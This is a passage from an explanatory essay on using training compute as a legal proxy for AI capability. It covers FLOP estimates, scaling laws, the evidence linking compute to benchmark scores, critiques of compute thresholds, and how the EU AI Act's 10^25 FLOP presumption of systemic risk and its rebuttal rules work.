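# Training compute as a legal proxy for AI capability

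## Training compute, capability and risk: three different things

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Laws in the European Union, the United States and South Korea use this number to decide which models need extra oversight, and they place additional duties on developers whose training runs pass a set figure. Lawmakers worry about what people might do with very capable models, and what such models might do without anyone intending it. The laws use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

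Most laws on products use the product's intended use to determine whom they bind. A law on medical devices, for example, covers things that companies sell to diagnose or treat patients, and a law on hiring software covers programs that rank applicants. A general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products, has no single intended use. The same model can draft contracts, write code and answer questions about chemistry, and nobody, including its developer, knows all its uses. Nor can a law easily rely on a list of capabilities instead. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission judged it "not feasible" to draw up a precise list of the capabilities that make a model general-purpose.

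Timing makes this harder. If lawmakers want a developer to protect a model from theft during training, or to warn the authorities in advance, the duty has to apply before the finished model exists. At that point the developer does have a plan for how large the model will be, how much data it will learn from, and how many chips will run and for how long. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a leading model often takes tens of thousands of processors and millions of dollars to train, so companies have good reason to work out the amount of computation beforehand.

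### What the words mean

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. A compute threshold is a total number of operations above which a legal consequence follows, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, because chip makers use almost the same letters for FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the conversion for Nvidia's widely used A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

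Capability is what a model can do when someone competent prompts it and gives it suitable tools, whether or not anyone has tested it. A test score is only evidence of capability, and a low score may result from poor testing. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm. It depends partly on capability, but also on who uses the model, where they use it and what safeguards it has.

A model trained with a lot of compute can have narrow capabilities, and a small amount of extra compute can make a model much more capable. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that a developer trains only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP. That is ten times the amount the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model, yet the model can only transcribe. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a small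 language model whose score on a test of mathematical reasoning rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as the original training.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates the difference between capability and risk with a model that helps scientists develop medicines and might also help terrorists develop toxins. The capability is the same in both cases, but the expected harm depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well prepared everyone else is.

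### How training works, and how to count it

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. In post-training, which follows, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and train it further through reinforcement learning, which uses people's preferences or rewards for success. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and can use tools. Inference is running the finished model each time somebody uses it, and inference compute is the computation this takes. The balance between the training stages varies. Erben and colleagues put the fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at roughly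 1% of its pretraining compute, but post-training took about 20% of the total for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

For pretraining there is a simple estimate, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out and which *UberWeb* (2026) still calls the standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run.

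The 6 in 6ND is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N for a model with N parameters. The computer then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. According to *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, this is because the computer has to calculate corrections both for the parameters and for the values passed between the layers. The backward pass therefore adds 4N operations, bringing the total to 6N per token and 6ND for D tokens. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token.

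The estimate leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. That cost grows with the length of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues found it small enough to ignore when the model's width, the count of numbers that represent each token inside it, is well above one twelfth of the passage length in tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, which did most of its pretraining on passages of about 8,000 tokens, a twelfth is under 700, and models of that size have widths in the many thousands. (When the Commission carried this condition into its guidelines, it compared passage length with the number of parameters instead of the width. Any model of legal interest would pass that test millions of times over.)

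Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient worked case because Meta published the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. One A100 running at full speed would take about 3,900 years to do that much computation. Meta split the work across as many as 16,384 newer chips.

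DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later, needs more care. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the parameters sit in separate sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and its pretraining ran over 14.8 trillion tokens. Idle parameters do no arithmetic, so N should be the active number, and both Erben and colleagues and *UberWeb* count it that way:

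6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, eighteen times the correct figure. This is far above the EU's 10^25 threshold, while the correct figure is below it, so misreading one symbol could change a model's apparent legal status.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Llama 3.1 405B used more than eleven times as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek-V3, yet DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison. This is partly due to algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute.

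### Proxies and their errors

Laws often use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the law is meant to control. Speed limits, for example, are meant to prevent dangerous driving, but danger depends on the road, the weather, the car and the driver, and two honest witnesses may disagree about it. Because a speed limit is a number, drivers know in advance what it requires, and a police officer with a radar gun can prove a breach without having to show that the driving was dangerous.

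Rules with a number in them make errors. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it catches cases outside its purpose and under-inclusive when it misses cases it was meant to catch, and most numerical rules are both. A speed limit, for example, makes it illegal for an alert driver to go slightly over the limit on an empty motorway at noon, though this endangers hardly anyone. It also allows an exhausted driver to keep just under the limit in thick fog, which is dangerous.

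Compute thresholds can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. If the purpose is to oversee highly capable general-purpose models, a threshold based on compute alone would also cover large models that only transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather. The Commission excludes these by also considering what a model can produce and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Under-inclusion is the harder problem. If Llama 3.1 405B belonged above the threshold in 2024, it is difficult to justify leaving DeepSeek-V3 below it.

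A legislature could lower the threshold, but to cover DeepSeek-V3 it would have to go down to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, where it would also cover weaker models trained with as much compute. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both at once takes a better proxy or a second test. Heim and Koessler add that regulators are very unsure how much risk comes with any given amount of compute, which means they may not know which error they are making.

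### Selecting models, and deciding what to require of them

How much these errors matter depends on what happens to a model above the line. A driver who exceeds a speed limit has broken the law, but some other thresholds only identify what needs a closer look. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union has to assess the systemic risks it creates. Having that many users is a reason to check for harm but doesn't prove that the platform does any. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments start by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant has passed some level, and go deeper only if it has.

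Heim and Koessler cite both as precedents and argue that compute should serve the same function, as an "initial filter". If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to submit a notification and run a round of tests. If exceeding the threshold instead meant a ban on release, or a fixed list of expensive safeguards, the same mistake would burden the developer far more, and no later step would correct it. In general, they argue that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final the requirements should be. They allow for some precautions at the compute threshold, such as securing a model's parameters against theft, as long as the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

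Taking a closer look at models above the compute threshold deals well with over-inclusion but does little about under-inclusion. A capable model below the threshold never gets that closer look unless the law provides another route. The AI Act provides one by allowing the Commission to designate a model on other criteria.

Koessler and colleagues make the filter part of a larger scheme with separate compute, capability and risk thresholds. Compute thresholds identify the models that deserve scrutiny. Most decisions then depend on capability thresholds. If evaluators find that a model can, for example, provide instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, its developer has to add safety measures before going further. Risk thresholds set the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Aviation already uses them. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued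 safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a specified amount of economic damage.

In principle, a risk threshold is the best kind to use, because it concerns the harm itself. But estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable, and a company that needs a low estimate to release its product has an incentive to produce one. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to be used mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model could contribute to the harm, and then identify the capability at which, without safeguards, the risk would exceed the limit. Models would be tested for that capability. In 2024 they found that companies did only part of this. Most asked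 whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make a capability threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

The labels are not always reliable. OpenAI's 2023 safety policy called its limits "risk thresholds", but defined them by what models could do, not by the likelihood or severity of harm. The AI Act uses all three ideas in a single classification. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and on that basis classes it as a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm linked to the most capable general-purpose models. The presumption stands unless the company disproves it. Some statutes elsewhere leave out the capability step and define "frontier model", which ordinarily means a model among the most capable of its time, by training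 compute alone.

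## Why lawmakers use compute to stand in for capability

A law that sorts models by training compute depends on a chain of claims, any one of which could fail while the others held:

1. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error.
2. Lower prediction error brings more capability.
3. More capability makes graver harm possible.
4. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and other people can count and check it afterwards.
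5. Few developers can afford very high totals.

If all five premises are roughly true, they support using compute only as a first filter, an easy way to find the models that most deserve a closer look. A compute threshold may still catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and the premises give no reason to set it at 10^25 FLOP rather than elsewhere.

### More compute, lower prediction error

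During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, the usual measure of prediction error, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of about 2.3. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict loss from the size of the model and the amount of training.

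The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, as in 6ND. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know for certain which word follows "My sister's name is". The second term is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text.

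Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions. The constants they published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded one exponent too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. Their constants also implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected version agrees with the 20:

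L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

These constants can be used to calculate how much ten times more compute lowers the loss. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute, calculated as 6ND, was about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. For ten times more compute, that means multiplying each by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The table below shows two such tenfold increases. Its last column converts the loss into the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct token.

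| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Probability of right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 | 14.6% |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 | 15.2% |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053, or less than 3%. The second lowers it by 0.035 and takes the model past the EU's threshold. Each increase removes about a third of the remaining reducible error, so the reductions keep getting smaller. No amount of compute would raise the probability above 16.2%, the value that corresponds to E.

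Two developers can spend the same compute and end up with different losses. Chinchilla had the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference about half as large as the gain from ten times more compute. Chinchilla also did better on a wide range of tests. Developers also don't always aim for the lowest loss. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. Even Llama 3.1 405B, a large model, was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter.

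The formula is also less reliable for models much larger than those in the experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test that fitted the formula to the lower-compute training runs in Hoffmann's data and then used it to predict the higher-compute ones, up to 50 times larger. The predictions got worse as the gap widened. Regulators care most about models bigger than any that exist, for which the formula is least reliable. Still, the first premise requires only that loss go down as compute goes up, and a filter can tolerate a good deal of error about how far.

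### From lower error to particular skills

An improvement of 0.053 in loss could matter for safety, small as it looks, because loss is an average over all tokens, and many of them are either easy for any model or impossible for every model. If the whole improvement fell on the one token in fifty that requires a fact or a step of reasoning, the model would give the right answer in those places about 14 times the probability it gave before. The same fall in loss could also come from slightly better punctuation everywhere, so the average alone is not enough to tell which happened.

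Even when a skill improves steadily, scores on a test of it may not. In a calculation with 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes correctly about 1% of the time. Its success rate rises to 12% at 90% accuracy per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. If people check only the final answers, they see almost nothing for a long time and then a sudden new ability, even though marking each step would show gradual progress. Heim and Koessler likewise write of "apparent jumps" that depend on how finely people measure.

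Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast, because a researcher would have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change as well as that of the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30% and its nearest rival 25%, and so gets the question right. A larger model might give the correct option 35% and the rival 40%, and so get the question wrong even though it has become better at predicting the right answer. Heim and Koessler note that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though in some of these cases even larger models did better again.

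The second premise is therefore safest as a claim about averages over many tasks. A regulator who knows only that a model was trained with 10^26 FLOP can expect it to be more capable in general than a contemporary model trained with 10^24. The regulator would still have to test whether it can find a new software vulnerability.

### How closely compute tracks test scores

The broadest evidence combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 test scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark gets a difficulty number. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on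 41 benchmarks.

Capability measured this way rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Because the method uses no information about compute, this is evidence for the second premise. To find the slope, Ho and colleagues compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in the same generation share their training methods and data. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 points, a bit more than a third of the 1.05-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

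That slope is uncertain. It rests on twelve models, and a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of 0.46 points in the Llama 2 generation but only 0.28 in Llama 3.1. Including all models would give more data, but Epoch AI points out that capability correlates strongly with release date as well as with compute. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so it is hard to separate their effects. A single index also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46.

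*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much of the difference in performance between language models comes from compute. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compares their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among those from ten major developers. Most of the rest came from differences between developers and between individual models.

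Compute mattered much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues broke down the scores of the best models by source and found that compute made up 77% of the total for Llama 2 70B, the leader in the earliest part of their data, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the leader in the last part. These figures can be consistent with the 32%, which describes how well compute separates one model from another. The best models owed most of their performance to enormous compute, even though compute was a mediocre guide to which ordinary models were better.

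By their estimates, a tenfold increase in training compute would raise a model's score on a single test from 50% to about 69%, after adjusting for developer and release date. A model at 90% would rise only to about 95%, since it has little room left to improve. For the larger half of the major developers' models, which are the ones thresholds concern, the same increase would raise a score of 50% to only about 61%.

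The spread in efficiency may be the most useful number for a lawmaker. Even after allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th to perform equally well. The EU's threshold is only a factor of 10 below the 10^26 FLOP that some American laws use. Compute is therefore a poor way to rank models near either threshold, since an efficient model just below it could easily be more capable than an inefficient one well above it. But across the whole field, compute varied far more than efficiency did. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, so a compute threshold is still good at separating the largest models from small ones.

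These results have two limitations. Many companies do not publish their training compute, so the figures for large proprietary models are outsiders' estimates, though Mertens and colleagues still found that scaling was the main driver at the frontier when they left those models out. More seriously, they excluded reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computation when answering a question. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and the end of their data was a reasoning model, so the best evidence that compute is the main driver at the frontier comes from a kind of model that no longer advances it.

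The third premise is that capability makes graver harm possible. A more capable model is more useful to somebody who wants to do damage, and its failures matter more because people rely on it more. But harm depends on much besides capability, and each extra step between compute and risk weakens the correlation between them. If compute, loss, capability and risk formed a simple chain in which each had a correlation of 0.8 with the next, the correlation between compute and risk would be only 0.51. For this reason, Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

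### Early, countable and expensive

If regulators only needed a measure that closely matched danger, they would do better to test capabilities directly. The case for compute therefore relies just as heavily on the fourth and fifth premises, which are about practicality. Heim and Koessler list six features that make compute useful to a regulator. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), a law article that Heim co-wrote, gives a closely matching list of six and sets it against the ways a threshold could fail.

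| Heim and Koessler | Pistillo and colleagues | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Correlates with capabilities and thus risk | Some small specialised models, such as tools for designing proteins, may be dangerous too |
| Hard to circumvent | Essential for training, so hard to cut without losing performance | Developers might combine several models that each stay below the line, or move to another country |
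| Easy to measure | Objective and quantifiable | The industry has no standard way of measuring and reporting it |
| Measurable before development and deployment | Developers can estimate it before training | Plans can change during training |
| Outsiders can verify it | Outsiders can verify it after training | Regulators need access to somebody's records |
| Tracks cost | Indicates the developer's resources | Computing keeps getting cheaper |

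Unlike most alternatives, compute can be checked by outsiders. Large developers often rent their chips from cloud companies, which already bill by the hour for each chip. Pistillo and colleagues point out that these billing records could be used to calculate total operations. The cloud company would not have to see the model's design or training data. A capability test requires access to the model, and its result can change if a question is worded slightly differently or if the test questions were in the training data.

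Pistillo and colleagues describe another use for compute that does not depend on a statutory threshold. A court hearing a negligence claim might treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen some kinds of harm. A government agency might consider the run's size when judging whether a model threatens national security. Compute would be one piece of evidence among several, and a judge could weigh it in light of the other facts.

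The fifth premise is the most likely to weaken with time. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. They assumed a low rental price and left out salaries and earlier experiments. A company that can spend $70 million on one training run can presumably afford to test the result, whereas a university laboratory would never come near the threshold. But Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, the price of a given training run would fall to a tenth in about seven years, so a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $7 million in 2031.

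Spending has grown as well. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. In mid-2024, only a handful of models had passed 10^25 by Heim and Koessler's count, and none had officially passed 10^26. The number of developers will grow more slowly than the number of models, because one company can train many models. Even so, a fixed threshold that once covered a few unusual models could eventually cover more than a regulator can examine carefully.

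### Hooker's objection

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. In a 2024 essay quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concluded that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. The objection is that compute is only one of several things that determine what a model can do, and that better methods keep reducing the compute a given capability needs.

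Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on the essay, lists some factors other than compute that affect a model's capability. Developers can remove duplicate and low-quality text from the training data, use a stronger model's answers to teach a weaker one, or let a model use outside tools. The paper cites small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. It warns that a threshold could lead regulators to examine large, harmless models while missing more capable ones, and could encourage developers to work on staying below the threshold instead of on safety.

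Those examples are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare models by number of parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, but by the 6ND estimate Chinchilla used nearly twice as much training compute because it was trained on far more text. So in some cases where a small model beat a larger one, the small model had used more compute. The 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found is much better evidence for Hooker's view because their comparison accounts for compute.

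Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. Heim and Koessler, citing Hooker, agree that the relationship between compute and capability is loose and may loosen further. But they want to use compute only as a first filter, which requires only that dangerous models be much more common above the threshold than below it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that when a law requires only registration, a mistake usually means that some company does unnecessary paperwork.

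Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024 in an AI policy publication, responds to the objection that regulators should look only at what models can really do. Somebody would then have to test every model for dangerous capabilities, including thousands that foreseeably have none. Large companies could pay for that, but many start-ups could not. This is a good argument for having some filter, but it supports compute in particular only if other simple filters are worse. The article does argue that the number of users or the money spent tracks performance less closely, and that many alternatives can be measured only after release.

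The filter reply only partly answers Hooker's objection. A rough correlation is enough to make a filter useful, but it is not enough to estimate how many dangerous models the filter misses. Because the relationship is changing rapidly, even a good estimate may be wrong a year later.

### What a filter saves and what it misses

Suppose developers release 200 general-purpose models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous, meaning that a thorough evaluation would find a capability that calls for extra safeguards. Suppose also that a compute threshold selects 30 of the 200, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones.

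The compute threshold is a poor measure of danger, since 22 of the 30 models above it are harmless and it misses a fifth of the dangerous ones. But it works well as a filter. About 27% of the models above the threshold are dangerous, compared with just over 1% of those below. Picking 30 models at random would catch 1.5 dangerous ones on average, while the threshold catches 8.

Now suppose that each evaluation costs $1 million and always finds the danger if there is one. Evaluating the 30 selected models costs $30 million, or $3.75 million for each dangerous model found. Evaluating all 200 costs $200 million. That is an extra $170 million to find the two dangerous models the threshold missed, or $85 million each.

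Whether the filter's $170 million saving justifies missing two dangerous models depends on how much harm evaluating them would prevent. If a missed model would cause, on average, $20 million of harm that safeguards could have stopped, the two misses cost $40 million and the filter is clearly the better choice. If the average is $1 billion, they cost $2 billion, far more than the filter saves. The break-even point is $85 million per model. If evaluations found only half of the dangerous models they examined, it would double to $170 million, because the regulator would expect to find just one of the two.

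A regulator could also choose a number of evaluations between 30 and 200. It might lower the threshold to include the next 30 models and find one of the two missed ones, at a cost of $30 million. Finding the other would then mean evaluating up to 140 more. The supply of skilled evaluators may be a tighter limit than money. If there are only enough for 40 models a year, the regulator cannot test all 200 thoroughly and needs some way to decide which 40 to test first.

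In the example, the threshold caught 8 of the 10 dangerous models. A real regulator would know about those 8 but not the other two, because nobody would have evaluated the models below the line. It could test some of the models below the line at random, but dangerous ones are so rare there that it would learn little from a small sample. A random 20 of the 170 would include at least one of the two dangerous models only about 22% of the time.

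## Compute as a rebuttable presumption: the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets its regulator correct both kinds of error that a compute threshold produces. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a capable model to the Act's most closely supervised category even if it was trained with too little compute to cross the threshold. A company whose model does cross the threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in that category. Both corrections are possible because the Act treats a large training run only as evidence that a model belongs there.

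### From compute to systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Evaluators are meant to establish this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Under the same article, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have these capabilities without that evaluation.

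Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption. In many countries, a court can presume that someone who has been missing for seven years is dead. The family can then settle the estate without proving the death, but the presumption ends if the missing person comes home. In both cases the law infers something hard to establish from a fact that is fairly easy to establish, and allows proof that the inference is wrong.

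Classifying a model as having systemic risk adds to its provider's duties. A provider is the company or person, anywhere in the world, that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market. Every provider has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, the provider also has to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Providers of free, open-source models can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk.

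In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission interprets the definition of high-impact capabilities as covering models "amongst the most advanced", although read literally it would cover only models at least as good as the best. The Commission expects the required level to change as capabilities increase. Because the test is relative, a model that can help a criminal write malware may stop meeting it when better models come out, even though it is still just as useful to that criminal. The definition therefore works well for monitoring the most advanced models but poorly for monitoring every model above a fixed level of danger.

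### Notifying the Commission before the model exists

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run begins. For example, a company that decides on 1 March to train a model with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, starting in May, has to notify by 15 March, before the model exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company has to keep monitoring its compute, because later training could still push the total above it.

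The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. Erben and colleagues, whose study for the Joint Research Centre drew partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies, suggest that developers usually know a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pretraining run. They point out that notice this early is of limited use for assessing risk, because the model has not yet been trained. They would prefer notification in three stages: when the company commits the computing power, when training ends, and when the model is final.

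### What a rebuttal needs

A provider may contest the classification by submitting arguments "with its notification". The timing is a problem because a provider that notifies on time has to argue about the abilities of a model it has not yet trained.

The Commission deals with this by accepting forecasts. A provider should submit the benchmark results it has or expects, for example from an analysis of how scores rise with scale. The Commission also strongly advises including anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, parameter count, training data and methods, the tools it will use, and how much text it can take in at once. But scaling laws are a poor guide to particular skills. A company can reasonably forecast that its model will be weaker overall than the leading models, but a forecast that it will lack a specific dangerous skill is much less reliable.

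The provider bears the burden of producing evidence and must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that manifestly call the presumption into question. Article 52 allows an exemption only "exceptionally". The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a reasonable case if it can show that the model trails the most advanced ones on a wide range of tests. If it had used twenty times as much compute, it would need to explain why the model was not more capable.

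In principle, a provider could also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The wording of Article 52 allows this, since it refers to the absence of systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". However, the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for this argument. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing, and the safeguards count towards meeting that duty. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could use its safeguards to escape the rules under which the Commission checks whether they work. It also leaves few other grounds for arguing that a high-impact model poses no systemic risk, and the guidelines give no example of such an argument that would succeed.

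Submitting arguments does not suspend any duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still classify the model as one with systemic risk later on other grounds.

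It is unclear whether any provider has succeeded in rebutting the presumption. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not its decisions to exempt models, so a model's absence from the list might be the only public sign of a successful rebuttal. There is also a commercial reason to expect few attempts, since a company would have to tell the Commission that its new model is well behind the best ones, which would presumably contradict its marketing.

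### Adding a model below the threshold

A model below 10^25 FLOP can still be a model with systemic risk. If it has high-impact capabilities, it meets the legal test whatever its compute, though without the presumption somebody has to show this. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. It has to base that decision on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which are:

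- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
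- the number of registered end users

The annex gives these criteria no weights and doesn't set a minimum number to meet. Compute is also on the list, so a total just below the threshold can still count against a model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 is below the threshold, but the Commission could have cited its benchmark wins over Llama 3.1 405B, along with its number of parameters and users, without having to argue that its training used a lot of compute.

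The Commission can start this process itself or act on a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. The alert has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then request information from the provider or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to designate it. (Article 52 mentions only alerts about a concrete risk as a basis for designation. This probably makes little difference, since the Commission can always act on its own initiative.)

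Designation is harder to use than the presumption, because the regulator has to find the model and make the case. The two routes compare as follows:

| | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Model designated under Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The provider, by notifying | The Commission, with or without an alert |
| Who has to make a case | The provider, to get out | The Commission, to bring the model in |
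| When the extra duties start | When the model meets the legal condition | When the provider learns of the decision |
| Way out | Arguments sent with the notification | Reassessment after six months, for new reasons |

A provider whose model is above the threshold may have extra duties before release, but duties for a capable model below it may come later, because the Commission may not hear of the model until people are already using it. If anyone can download the model's parameters by then, designation can impose duties on the provider but can't recall the copies already downloaded.

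As the last row of the table shows, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment every six months, and may well succeed as newer models overtake its own. Oddly, Article 52 gives no matching right to a provider whose model crossed the compute threshold and who failed to rebut the presumption, even though whether that model is among the most advanced depends just as much on how it compares with others.

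### The lower figure of 10^23 FLOP

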